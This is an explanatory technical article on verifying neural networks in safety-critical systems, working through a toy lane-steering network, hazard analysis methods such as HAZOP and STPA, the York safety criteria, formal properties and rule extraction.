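# Decomposing neural network functions for safety verification against identified hazards

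## Neural networks in safety-critical systems: the background

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, help diagnose disease and control vehicles. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong result can contribute to injury, death or serious damage. Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its makers have to show that it is acceptably safe. For a network, this includes showing that it never gives certain outputs in certain situations. Safety verification is the attempt to prove this. Proving it for a whole network at once is often too difficult, so researchers have tried to decompose the function into parts, establish something about each part and combine the results into a conclusion about the whole.

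### What a trained network computes

A network takes in a vector, that is, a list of numbers such as the brightness values of an image, and returns another vector, such as a score for each kind of object that the image might show. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this as a function $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ composed of layers, each of which works on the result of the layer before it:

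$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sigma_i(\mathbf{W}_i \mathbf{z}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i)$$

Layer $i$ receives a vector $\mathbf{z}_{i-1}$, which for the first layer is the network's input. The layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights $\mathbf{W}_i$, adds a vector of constants $\mathbf{b}_i$, called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma_i$, called the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so a network of ReLUs is also piecewise linear. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) starts from this fact.

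A toy network has all of these ingredients. Let the input $x$ be a car's distance in metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and the output $y$ a steering command in degrees, positive to the right. The first layer has four ReLU units, and the second layer adds up their values with different weights:

$$y = -2\max(0, x) + 200\max(0, x - 1.21) - 400\max(0, x - 1.23) + 200\max(0, x - 1.25)$$

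For a car one metre to the right of centre, only the first unit is above zero, and the command is $-2$, meaning two degrees to the left. As long as the weights stay fixed, the same input gives the same output. Some systems keep adjusting their weights in service. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes this as inconsistent with conventional safety standards, which require a fresh assessment of every change before the system returns to operation.

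The weights of the toy network are picked by hand. In a real network they come from training, usually by stochastic gradient descent. A program runs samples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers use training mostly where they cannot write the function down. Nobody can list the arrangements of pixels that depict a pedestrian, but pictures of pedestrians are easy to collect. The mapping the designers want, the desired function, therefore exists only as a collection of samples and some general intentions. Training produces a learned function, which fits the samples more or less well, but the samples do not specify what it should do on other inputs. Engineers also cannot trace a weight back to a clause in the specification, as they can with a line of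 code in an ordinary program.

### Faults, failures and hazards

Safety engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it.

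A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it strictly as a state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst conditions in the environment. The international guide that the IET follows defines it more loosely as a "potential source of harm". The stricter definition is more useful for work on neural networks because it places the hazard in the whole system rather than in the network. For example, a car leaving the road is a hazard. A number in the car's steering computer can only contribute to that hazard, and it is a hazardous output if it can do so in the situation in which the network produces it. A safety requirement is a condition that engineers derive from a hazard and impose on a component.

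Suppose the toy network steers a real car. Analysts have identified leaving the road as a hazard, and from it they derive the safety requirement that the command must never point further right when the car is between 1 and 1.5 metres to the right of centre. At $x = 1.23$ the formula gives $+1.54$, which violates this requirement. The fault is the set of three large weights that produce this spike, and it stays dormant while the car is outside a band about a centimetre and a half wide. Once the car enters the band, the wrong value in the computer is an error, and its delivery to the steering is a failure. The hazard may still not arise, since the car may cross the band in a fraction of a second and straighten up again. If the car does leave the road, whether anyone is harmed depends on what is in its path.

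A failure need not cause a hazard, and a hazard can arise even when every component meets its specification. Leveson (2011) cites the accident of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw. The aircraft's software was designed to prevent the thrust reversers, which help brake a landed plane, from opening in flight. Because of aquaplaning and other factors, the software registered the plane as still airborne when it was already on the runway. The logic worked as designed and prevented the pilots from using the reversers when they needed them. Avižienis and colleagues cover such cases by also counting it as a failure when a system follows a specification that did not adequately describe its function.

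Engineers must address all of this in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, or that something adequately makes up for any it misses. It also requires evidence that the requirements are valid, meaning that engineers derived them by thorough analysis and that they fit the system as built. The Warsaw software would have satisfied the first demand but not the second. The evidence can include test results and analysis, and for neural networks the problem is the balance between the two.

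### Testing and proof

A tester might check the toy network against its requirement at every five centimetres from 1 metre to 1.5. All eleven commands fall between $-2$ and $-3$, which meets the requirement, but the tests miss the spike between 1.20 and 1.25. A finer grid would find it, but larger weights could make a spike narrower than the spacing of any given grid. The tests show that the network meets the requirement at eleven inputs, but the requirement covers every input in the range.

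The gap is much wider for real networks. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take more than $10^{24000}$ forms. Liu and colleagues call the input space effectively infinite and note that networks which do well on a large sample may still go wrong in new situations or under adversarial attack, in which someone slightly alters an input to provoke a wrong output. Good results on a large and representative sample are still evidence that errors are rare under similar conditions, which is enough for many purposes, so it does not follow that trained networks are full of spikes like the one above.

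Testing alone is often not enough to verify a safety function, because the permitted failure rates are so low. The IET gives the range in current standards as between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour for functions in continuous use, and considers it unlikely that anyone could demonstrate such rates for an AI system by testing alone. If failures arrive at a constant rate, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than 340 years. Even that assumes that the test roads resemble the roads on which customers will drive, and the testing would have to start again if the network were retrained.

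A proof can cover every position without testing each one because it uses the network's weights, which the eleven tests ignored. Within the range of the requirement, the toy function bends only at 1.21, 1.23 and 1.25, and a unit switches on at each of these points. Its graph is straight between bends, so the highest point of each piece is at one of its ends. It is therefore enough to check the values at 1, 1.21, 1.23, 1.25 and 1.5, which are $-2$, $-2.42$, $+1.54$, $-2.5$ and $-3$. The requirement fails because the value at 1.23 is positive. If an engineer halves the three large weights, that value drops to $-0.46$, and the same five evaluations prove that the command points left at every position in the range. Larger networks have far too many pieces to check by hand, so researchers have written programs, called verifiers, that attempt the proof with cleverer methods.

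All of these programs check whether any permitted input can produce a forbidden output. For a network that acts as a controller, *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo et al., 2019) defines the permitted inputs as valid states of the system and the forbidden outputs as control actions that engineers already know to be unsafe. If a program finds an input that produces a forbidden output, anyone can confirm the result by running that input through the network. A proof that no such input exists covers every permitted input, including those that no tester thought of, but it does not show that engineers permitted and forbade the right things. For example, a proof that the Warsaw software always blocked the reversers when it registered flight would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the accident.

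### The restriction to advisory roles

In 2003 Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, computer scientists at the University of York, explained in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* why neural networks had been given so little responsibility in safety-critical systems. The networks were already in use in medicine, industrial process control and defence, but typically in advisory roles, where the network makes a suggestion and a person or a conventional system decides. One example is the prototype that D'Souza developed at City University in London and described in *Intelligent Monitoring of Small Transients in a Complex non-linear system* (2006). Its networks detect and diagnose disturbances in an industrial plant at an early stage to help a human operator.

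Kurd and Kelly attributed the restriction to the complete absence of analytical methods for certifying a network, not to poor performance. British defence standards distinguished arguments from testing and arguments from analysis, and a safety case for highly critical software needed both. Testing cannot cover every behaviour of either conventional software or a neural network, but an analyst can study conventional code, which fully describes the software's behaviour. A typical network's function is spread across its weights in a way that nobody could interpret, so an analyst had no way to begin looking for the source of a possible hazard.

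Much research aimed to make networks more accurate, which in Kurd and Kelly's view did not solve the safety problem. One technique combined several networks, each built by a different method, to capture more of the desired function. The combination did better on test sets, but no one could determine what function any of the individual networks computed. The test sets were also a weak point because they had to represent the desired function with a limited number of samples. Kurd and Kelly responded by proposing safety criteria for what a network must and must not do. In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (2007), written with Jim Austin, they still described advisory roles as the norm.

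An advisory role is a safeguard only if the person receiving the advice can tell when it is wrong and has time to act. The IET therefore lists some decision support systems, including some for clinicians and ambulance dispatch, as safety applications in their own right. It still keeps the old restriction as a last resort. If engineers can neither apply the existing standards to an AI component nor justify equivalent principles, it advises them to keep the component away from anything that affects safety or put a human in charge of it.

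Road regulators have moved past this. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for systems that handle the whole task of driving. The draft, which the American road safety agency put out for consultation in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), requires a valid safety case for each system. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on that safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The safety argument therefore carries more weight than before. The demonstrations that UN News mentions are simulation, track testing and trials on real roads, which are all forms of testing, so researchers still have to supply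 the analytical half that was missing in 2003.

Decomposition can start from either the desired function or the learned function. Designers can divide the desired function before training, for example by giving one component the job of estimating where the car is in its lane and another the job of choosing a steering command. Each part is then a sub-function with its own stated inputs, outputs and purpose. Analysts can also divide the learned function after training, but they have to find the parts in the trained network, and these may not match anything the designers had in mind. In a toy steering network, the designers wanted only a command that grows as the car strays from the centre of its lane. The learned function divides into two parts, the intended command from one unit and an unintended spike from the other three.

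## From an identified hazard to a requirement on the network

The spike in the toy steering network is dangerous because it occurs when the car is 1.23 metres to the right of its lane centre. The car is then close to the edge, and a command to steer further right can take it off the road. Working out how a network's output can lead to harm is called hazard analysis. Engineers have to do it before they can write a requirement, and a verifier can only check a requirement that someone has written down.

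### Failures and their severity

Hazard analysis begins with preliminary hazard identification. People who know the system and its surroundings list the states that could lead to harm, often starting from a checklist of hazards in similar systems. Kurd and Kelly regard this list as the basis for all the later steps. In functional hazard analysis, engineers then consider how each of the system's functions could fail, what the consequences would be, and how severe and likely they are.

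Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, work through an invented landing aid called the Smart Eye. Its neural networks search sensor images for runway lights, surfaces and markings in poor visibility and tell the pilot which of these reference objects they have found. The pilot may descend below a set decision height only if certain objects are visible, and the same applies again at 100 feet. The analysis produced four failures, each with a limit on its probability:

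| Failure | Effect | Severity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object found at the decision height | Pilot breaks off the landing | Minor | $10^{-3}$ |
| Objects lost below the decision height | Pilot breaks off the landing | Major | $10^{-5}$ |
| Objects lost below 100 feet | Pilot breaks off the landing | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ |
| Object matched to the wrong runway feature | Hard landing or flight into the ground | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ |

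The output "nothing found" has three different severities, depending on how close the aircraft is to the ground. An analyst who saw only the output could not tell which severity applied.

These ratings do not depend on whether engineers programmed a function or trained it. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) tried the method for the US Navy on a fictional system of package-carrying robots and found no gap in how it rates a function's importance for safety. They did add questions for learned functions, such as whether conventional code could do the job and how well the training data represent conditions in service.

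A limit on a system failure still has to become a requirement on the network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A network looks for the sign in camera images. The safety assessment allows the component that contains the network to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The component examines twelve images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in a single image with probability $p$, the component fails with probability

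$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This sum reaches the permitted 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the sum to about 5 in 100,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore meet the limit. But the calculation assumes that misses in the twelve images are independent, and snow on a sign could make the network miss it in all twelve. In the extreme case, where the twelve images always give the same result, the component fails with probability 0.1, which is 500 times the limit.

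Pai's requirement limits how often the network may be wrong. Engineers can check it by testing on a representative sample, and Pai calculates that this takes about 26,000 independent images. A verifier needs a different kind of requirement called a property, which is a formal statement that every input in a given set produces an output in a given set. A property allows no exceptions, so engineers have to define both sets exactly.

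### Guide words for inputs and outputs

Functional hazard analysis relies on someone thinking of each failure. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) makes the search for failures more systematic. It originated at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), and engineers have since adapted it to sensor readings and control signals.

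*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of experts divides the system into parts, called nodes, and lists attributes of each, such as a flow of data. The team then combines these attributes with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "early". Each combination suggests a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and possible remedies. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle uses a camera and a network to find its dock. Combining "no" with the flow of images from the camera gives a deviation in which no images arrive, so the vehicle takes no action and drifts in the current. One remedy is a second, acoustic guidance system.

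A variant for computer systems, SHARD, has five guide words for the information that passes between components. This suits a network, which receives one set of numbers and delivers another. For the toy steering network, the guide words might produce the following deviations:

| Guide word | Lane position going in | Steering command coming out |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The camera loses the lane markings and sends nothing | The steering receives no command |
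| Commission | The camera reports a position where there is no lane | A command arrives after the driver has taken over |
| Early | A position arrives before the camera is ready | The car turns back before it has passed an obstacle |
| Late | The position is half a second old | The correction comes after the car has left the lane |
| Value | Left and right are swapped | The command points right at 1.23 metres |

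A proof about the learned function can exclude the wrong value in the bottom right corner, but not a late or missing command, which depends on the hardware and software around the network. These deviations matter in practice. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applied SHARD and a second method to a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. Many of the hazards it found came from bad timing, premature actions and misreadings of the system's state, without any component failing.

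Qi and colleagues also apply guide words to the network's development and internal structure. They add words such as "perturbed", for data altered by an attacker, and treat blocks of layers as nodes. The causes they list at this level are mostly design choices, such as too few layers or an unsuitable learning rate. This analysis can help engineers build a better network, but it does not locate a dangerous behaviour in the weights of an existing one.

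HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design. At Warsaw the software did what its designers intended, so a search for deviations in the software could have missed the danger. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for which Thomas gave the strict definition of a hazard, analysts start from the hazards and look for control actions that could lead to them. A control action can be unsafe because a controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too briefly. Each of these counts as unsafe only in a stated context.

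In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a network that flies a simulated delivery drone through a forest. The network had learned by trial and error, and no part of it was labelled as the command to avoid an obstacle. They therefore divided the mission into phases and tested the drone on each, reporting results for the phase in which it passes a tree. In still air it got past a single tree in all 20 runs, although it came closer than the required 0.25 metres. In a wind of 9 metres per second it succeeded in only 55 per cent of runs, mainly because it steered too weakly or too strongly. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That limit seems generous, since the drone still failed in one run out of 20 at that wind speed.

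### The York criteria

Hazard analysis produces requirements for one particular system. Kurd and Kelly also wanted general conditions that any network in a safety-critical role should meet. Their top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its context. Four criteria support it, and in 2007 the York group set out the failures that each is meant to prevent:

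- G2: the network maps inputs to outputs safely. The failures are an unwanted, potentially hazardous output for a valid input, and an output that jumps over a series of inputs.
- G3: the network's behaviour is predictable and repeatable. This mainly concerns networks that go on learning in service. Such a network may start to give a hazardous output where it used to give a safe one, outgrow its memory or respond too slowly.
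- G4: the network tolerates faults in its inputs. The failure is a hazardous output in response to an input from outside the valid range.
- G5: the network does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the state of its inputs. The failure is an output that is missing or outside a safe region.

The toy network shows that meeting one criterion does not guarantee meeting another. Its weights are fixed, so its outputs are repeatable, as G3 requires, but the spike violates G2. If a broken sensor reports that the car is 40 metres from the centre of its lane, the formula gives a command of 80 degrees to the left, which violates G4. A limiter that cuts every command to at most 5 degrees would contain this error, and Kurd and Kelly suggest such bounds to meet G5. However, the limiter would not stop the spike, because 1.54 degrees to the right is well within the bounds.

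The 2003 version of G2 required the function to be "correctly mapped", meaning that it matched the target function, also called the desired function. The 2007 version required it to be "safely mapped", meaning that engineers had mitigated or controlled the potential hazards of the mapping. The later wording is easier to satisfy because nobody has written the desired function down in full, so engineers cannot check the whole learned function against it. To show that the mapping is safe, they need a list of hazards and an argument about each, but the whole safety argument then depends on that list.

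Kurd and Kelly had already allowed a network to represent only part of the target function, provided that engineers could identify and mitigate all the hazards of that part. By 2007 the York group, which had turned to hybrid networks built partly from rules, had proposed certifying networks on this "partial-but-safe" basis. A lane-keeping network that works only on motorways could qualify even if nobody knows how it would behave in a town. But a network returns an output for every input, including images of a town, so the system needs a way to detect inputs from outside the part that engineers analysed. Kurd and Kelly mention gating networks, which pass on only inputs from a validated region. The wind limit for the drone would need something similar, such as a wind sensor and a rule for what to do when the wind picks up.

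### When an output is hazardous

G5 depends on what counts as a hazardous output. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly defined a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function. This definition includes harmless outputs. If the Smart Eye fails to detect a few runway lights, its output departs from the target function, but the pilot can still land using the other objects it has detected. A steering command of $-2.1$ degrees where the designers wanted $-2$ also makes no practical difference.

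The definition also leaves out some dangerous outputs. Suppose the toy car is one metre to the right of its lane centre while a motorcycle is overtaking close on its left, and the network commands two degrees to the left. The designers wanted this command, and it meets the requirement that the car must not steer further right, but it could cause a collision. Changing the weights would not help, because the network receives only the lane position and so cannot vary its command according to whether the motorcycle is there.

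One could defend the definition by letting the specified set vary with the situation. An output $y$ is then hazardous if it lies outside a set $S(x)$ of outputs that are safe for the input $x$. This version is much closer to what hazard analysis produces, and it has the form of a property. It works only if $x$ contains all the information needed to tell safe outputs from dangerous ones. For the motorcycle, engineers would have to give the network another input or make another component responsible for that hazard.

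### A highway rule as a formula

Hazard analysis often produces requirements that are too vague to check in this way. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rate the risks of the networks self-driving cars use to perceive their surroundings. One of their safety goals is to detect objects reliably in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". A verifier cannot check this goal, because nobody has defined those scenarios as a set of inputs.

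A rule about neighbouring vehicles is easier to state exactly. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) studies a network that suggests how a car should move on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration as a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves). The hazard is a collision with a car in the next lane, and the rule is that the network must never suggest moving right when a vehicle is on the right.

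Suppose, for illustration, that $x_1$ is the car's own speed in metres per second, that $x_2$ is 1 if there is a vehicle on the right and 0 if not, and that $x_3$ is how far ahead that vehicle is in metres. The set of inputs to which the rule applies could then be

$$X = \{x \in \mathbb{R}^{84} : 20 \le x_1 \le 40,\; x_2 = 1,\; -10 \le x_3 \le 10,\; l_i \le x_i \le u_i \text{ for } i \ge 4\}$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values that the other inputs can take. If bell curve $k$ has weight $w_k(x)$ and mean sideways speed $\mu_k(x)$, positive to the right, the property is

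$$\sum_k w_k(x)\,\mu_k(x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ allows for drifting within the lane. Engineers can choose it by judgement or derive it from a model of how the car moves.

Cheng and colleagues checked the mirror image of this rule, which limits the mean speed to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. After making sure that the training data contained no such dangerous moves, they trained networks of several sizes on it. The verifier then calculated the highest mean speed to the left that each network could output with a vehicle there. The results ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, with no steady trend as the networks grew. Cheng and colleagues reported with surprise that not all of the networks met the safety property, even though the training data contained no dangerous moves. For the largest network, the verifier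 ran out of time before it found the maximum, but in about three hours it proved that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second.

That last proof is valid, but a proof's value depends on its threshold, and this one offers little protection. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, centred in adjacent lanes 3.5 metres wide, are 1.7 metres apart. At 3 metres per second, one car would close this gap in less than 0.6 seconds. At 0.47 metres per second it would take 3.6 seconds, which might give another system time to intervene.

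Using the mean can also hide a fairly likely move towards the other vehicle. Suppose that the network gives a weight of 0.3 to moving right, towards the other vehicle, at 2 metres per second and a weight of 0.7 to moving left at 1 metre per second. The mean is $0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1$ metres per second, so the property holds. Engineers could instead require every $\mu_k(x)$ to stay below $\varepsilon$. This would rule out the example, but it might also reject a network because of a curve with almost no weight.

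The set $X$ also leaves out some dangerous situations. If the car's sensors miss the vehicle on the right, $x_2$ is 0 and the property does not apply. It also does not apply to a vehicle 15 metres behind that is approaching fast, or to one two lanes away that is about to move into the same space. A network that never suggests a lane change would satisfy the property but could still brake without reason in front of a lorry, which is a different hazard and needs its own property.

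Some rules lose less when translated into a formula. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) apply their toolkit, *nn-dependability-kit*, which includes a verifier, to a network that chooses which vehicle a car's cruise control should follow. The network has ten input slots for detected vehicles. If the last two are empty, it must not choose either of them. An engineer enters the range of each input, the condition that slots nine and ten are empty, and the forbidden outputs nine and ten. The resulting formula covers the whole rule because the rule is only about the network's inputs and outputs.

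### Whether the hazard list is complete

An engineer can prove every property on the list and still overlook a hazard that is not on it. Experienced analysts do miss hazards. Pai reviewed the earlier safety assessment of the sign-warning system and found that it had treated a missing alert as the same thing as the loss of the alert function. But an alert can also fail to appear while the whole system is running, for example because the network has not recognised the sign.

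A systematic method reduces this risk. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) goes further, arguing that without one, developers cannot be highly certain that they have found every significant risk. Yet Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, report that developers of machine-learning products rarely use such methods, partly because the methods take a lot of time and expertise. Hong and colleagues propose letting language models do some of the work, with people checking the critical steps. Even a thorough analysis may still be incomplete, and Senczyszyn and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that theirs finds every way a loss could occur.

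The usual reply is that a hazard list can be useful without being final. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) treats listing every possible harm as intractable and relies on regularly updated collections of known hazards. When engineers learn of a new hazard, they can write a property for it and rerun the verifier on the same weights.

Engineers can also check how complete a list is. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) requires a language model carrying out STPA to consider all four types of unsafe action for every control action of every controller, and to give a reason whenever a type does not apply. A reviewer can then look for gaps without repeating the analysis.

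The toolkit by Cheng and colleagues measures how well a data set covers different driving conditions. Their example has five categories: weather, time of day, lane, road curvature and surface type. These give 72 combinations, and with 40 categories the number would exceed a trillion. The toolkit therefore counts pairs of conditions, such as rain at night, of which the example has only 57. Six photographs cover 32 of these pairs, and the toolkit suggests which scene to collect next. The coverage score reflects only the conditions that engineers thought to list, so a data set can cover all 57 pairs without containing a single image of roadworks, which are not among the categories.

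This limits what a proof can establish, but it is not a reason to prefer testing, because testers also choose their scenarios from what they know.

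## White-box and black-box analysis

Engineers who have written a property can look for evidence with black-box or white-box analysis. Black-box analysis uses only the network's inputs and outputs. For example, engineers feed in a lane position, record the steering command and repeat. White-box analysis also uses the weights and internal structure. A program can calculate with the weights even if nobody knows what each part of the network stands for. In arguing for a special type of network, the York group treats calculating with the weights and understanding them as the same thing.

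### Calculating without understanding

Take a slightly larger steering network with two inputs. One is the car's distance $p$ in metres to the right of its lane centre, and the other is the angle $h$ in degrees by which the car already points left. Three ReLU units, or neurons, feed the steering command $y$, which is again positive to the right:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.7p - 0.4h + 0.3)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; -0.5p + 0.6h + 0.2)$$
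$$u_3 = \max(0,\; 0.9p + 0.2h - 0.6)$$
$$y = -1.1u_1 + 0.6u_2 - 1.3u_3$$

It is hard to say what $u_1$ stands for. It mixes position and angle in proportions with no obvious significance, as neurons often do after training. Suppose the safety requirement is that the command must point left whenever $p$ is between 1 and 1.5 and $h$ is between 0 and 2. Within these ranges $u_1$ is at least 0.2, $u_2$ is at most 0.9 and $u_3$ is at least 0.3. Therefore

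$$y \le -1.1 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 - 1.3 \times 0.3 = -0.07$$

and the command points left for every permitted input. The bound is cautious, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ reach these limits when $h$ is 2 and $u_3$ reaches its limit when $h$ is 0. The highest command that the network can actually give is $-0.59$.

This proof doesn't need an interpretation of the three neurons, but it does need an interpretation of $p$, $h$ and $y$. Hazards are described in terms of cars and lanes, so engineers have to know what the network's inputs and outputs represent. That is already difficult if the input is a camera image.

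### Extracting rules from a network

Researchers have long tried to understand trained networks by turning them into if-then rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the early methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists the five criteria in their classification: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation required, whether the method works on other types of network, and "translucency". Translucency is the extent to which a method uses information about the network's internals. Decompositional methods extract rules from individual neurons and their weights, pedagogical methods infer rules from input-output behaviour, and eclectic methods combine the two.

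Decompositional extraction is easiest to follow on a single neuron. Suppose that a neuron in an emergency braking system has four inputs, each of which is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false: there is an object ahead ($A$), the object is near ($B$), the road is wet ($C$), and the object is moving away ($D$). The neuron switches on and the car brakes if

$$4A + 3B + C - 2D > 4.5$$

An analyst looks for conditions that switch the neuron on whatever the remaining inputs are. If $A$ and $B$ are true, the sum is lowest when the road is dry and the object is moving away, and it is then $4 + 3 - 2 = 5$. This is above 4.5, which gives the rule:

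IF an object is ahead AND it is near, THEN brake.

The neuron also switches on when an object is ahead, the road is wet and the object is not moving away, because $4 + 1 = 5$. No other combination is enough, so these two rules describe the neuron completely.

Four inputs have only 16 combinations, but each additional input doubles that number. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) observes that even recent decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks. These methods also assume that each neuron takes discrete values such as 0 and 1 after training, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). If the braking neuron instead has a common S-shaped activation, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the sum minus 4.5, it outputs 0.62 for a sum of 5 and 0.38 for a sum of 4. Rounding these values to "true" and "false" introduces an error that carries into the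 rules for the next layer.

A method can also analyze a network's internal neuron values without using its weights. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) runs a rule-learning program on recorded neuron values to find rules that link each layer to the next. The rules fit the recorded values but are not guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

Pedagogical extraction has the same weakness. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits the approach to Craven and Shavlik, who in 1994 treated rule extraction as the task of learning the network's function. An analyst runs the network on many inputs and trains a readable model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce its outputs. This works for any type of model. But a tree trained on the eleven tests of the toy steering network would produce the rule that the car steers left everywhere between 1 and 1.5 metres, which is false at 1.23.

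In the mid-1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* showed how to prove rules about a network whose individual neurons have no clear meaning. The method, validity interval analysis, gives every neuron an interval that must contain its value. To check a rule, a program assumes that the network gives the opposite answer and narrows the intervals, working forwards and backwards through the layers. If this leads to a contradiction, no input can break the rule.

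Thrun tried the method on a network with five hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table. The program started from single positions and widened the conditions as long as it could still prove the rule. One rule it found was that the arm is safe if its second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and its third at no more than 27.3 degrees. This rule covers 17.1 per cent of all configurations. On average, 11 rules covered more than half of the configurations, but 10,000 rules still covered only 84.4 per cent, because the rules became very specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The proofs apply to the network, which only approximates the arm, so a configuration that the network wrongly places just above the table could still cause a collision.

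*X-TREPAN* (2015) classifies Thrun's method as pedagogical extraction, which it describes as treating networks like black boxes. The method's rules map inputs directly to outputs, but their proofs use the network's weights. The traditional classification therefore obscures whether a rule comes from a sample of inputs or from a calculation that covers all of them, which is the difference that matters most for safety.

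### Networks built from rules

Kurd and Kelly favoured decompositional analysis, which is difficult on ordinary networks. The York group therefore proposed hybrid networks that start out as rules. An algorithm translates if-then rules into neurons and weights, training adjusts the weights, and another algorithm translates the result back into rules. The group's safety lifecycle has the shape of a W because the work moves back and forth between rules at the top and learning at the bottom:

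1. Experts write down what they know as rules, which may be incomplete or wrong, and analysts examine the rules for hazards.
2. An algorithm inserts the rules into a network, which learns from data and may gain new neurons. Between rounds of training, analysts extract the rules, check them for hazards, and edit them or choose new training data.
3. Analysts extract the refined rules and work out how further learning could make them dangerous, for example by removing or inverting a condition.
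4. The algorithm reinserts the corrected rules. The network can now go on learning, even in service, but it cannot add neurons and must stay within fixed bounds.
5. Engineers can extract the rules again at any time to see what has changed.

The braking neuron could have come from such a process. Suppose the experts wrote only the rule about an object that is ahead and near, the algorithm inserted it with two weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, and training then changed the numbers to those given above. Extraction would show that the experts' rule remained and that training had added another, under which the car brakes on a wet road even for a distant object. An analyst could recognise the added rule as dangerous, since the driver behind would not expect the car to brake.

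The group's most developed network was the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network, or SCANN. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, built it by adding constraints from hazard analysis to an existing type of network based on fuzzy rules. The conditions of a fuzzy rule can be partly met. A simple fuzzy controller might have one rule that commands $-2$ degrees when the car is about 1 metre to the right of its lane centre, and another that commands $-3$ degrees at about 1.5 metres. At 1.2 metres the rules might have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the controller outputs the weighted average, $-2.4$ degrees. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest input. If a constraint prevents learning from raising any rule's output above $-0.5$ degrees, the command will point left throughout the range, and a spike like the one at 1.23 metres cannot form.

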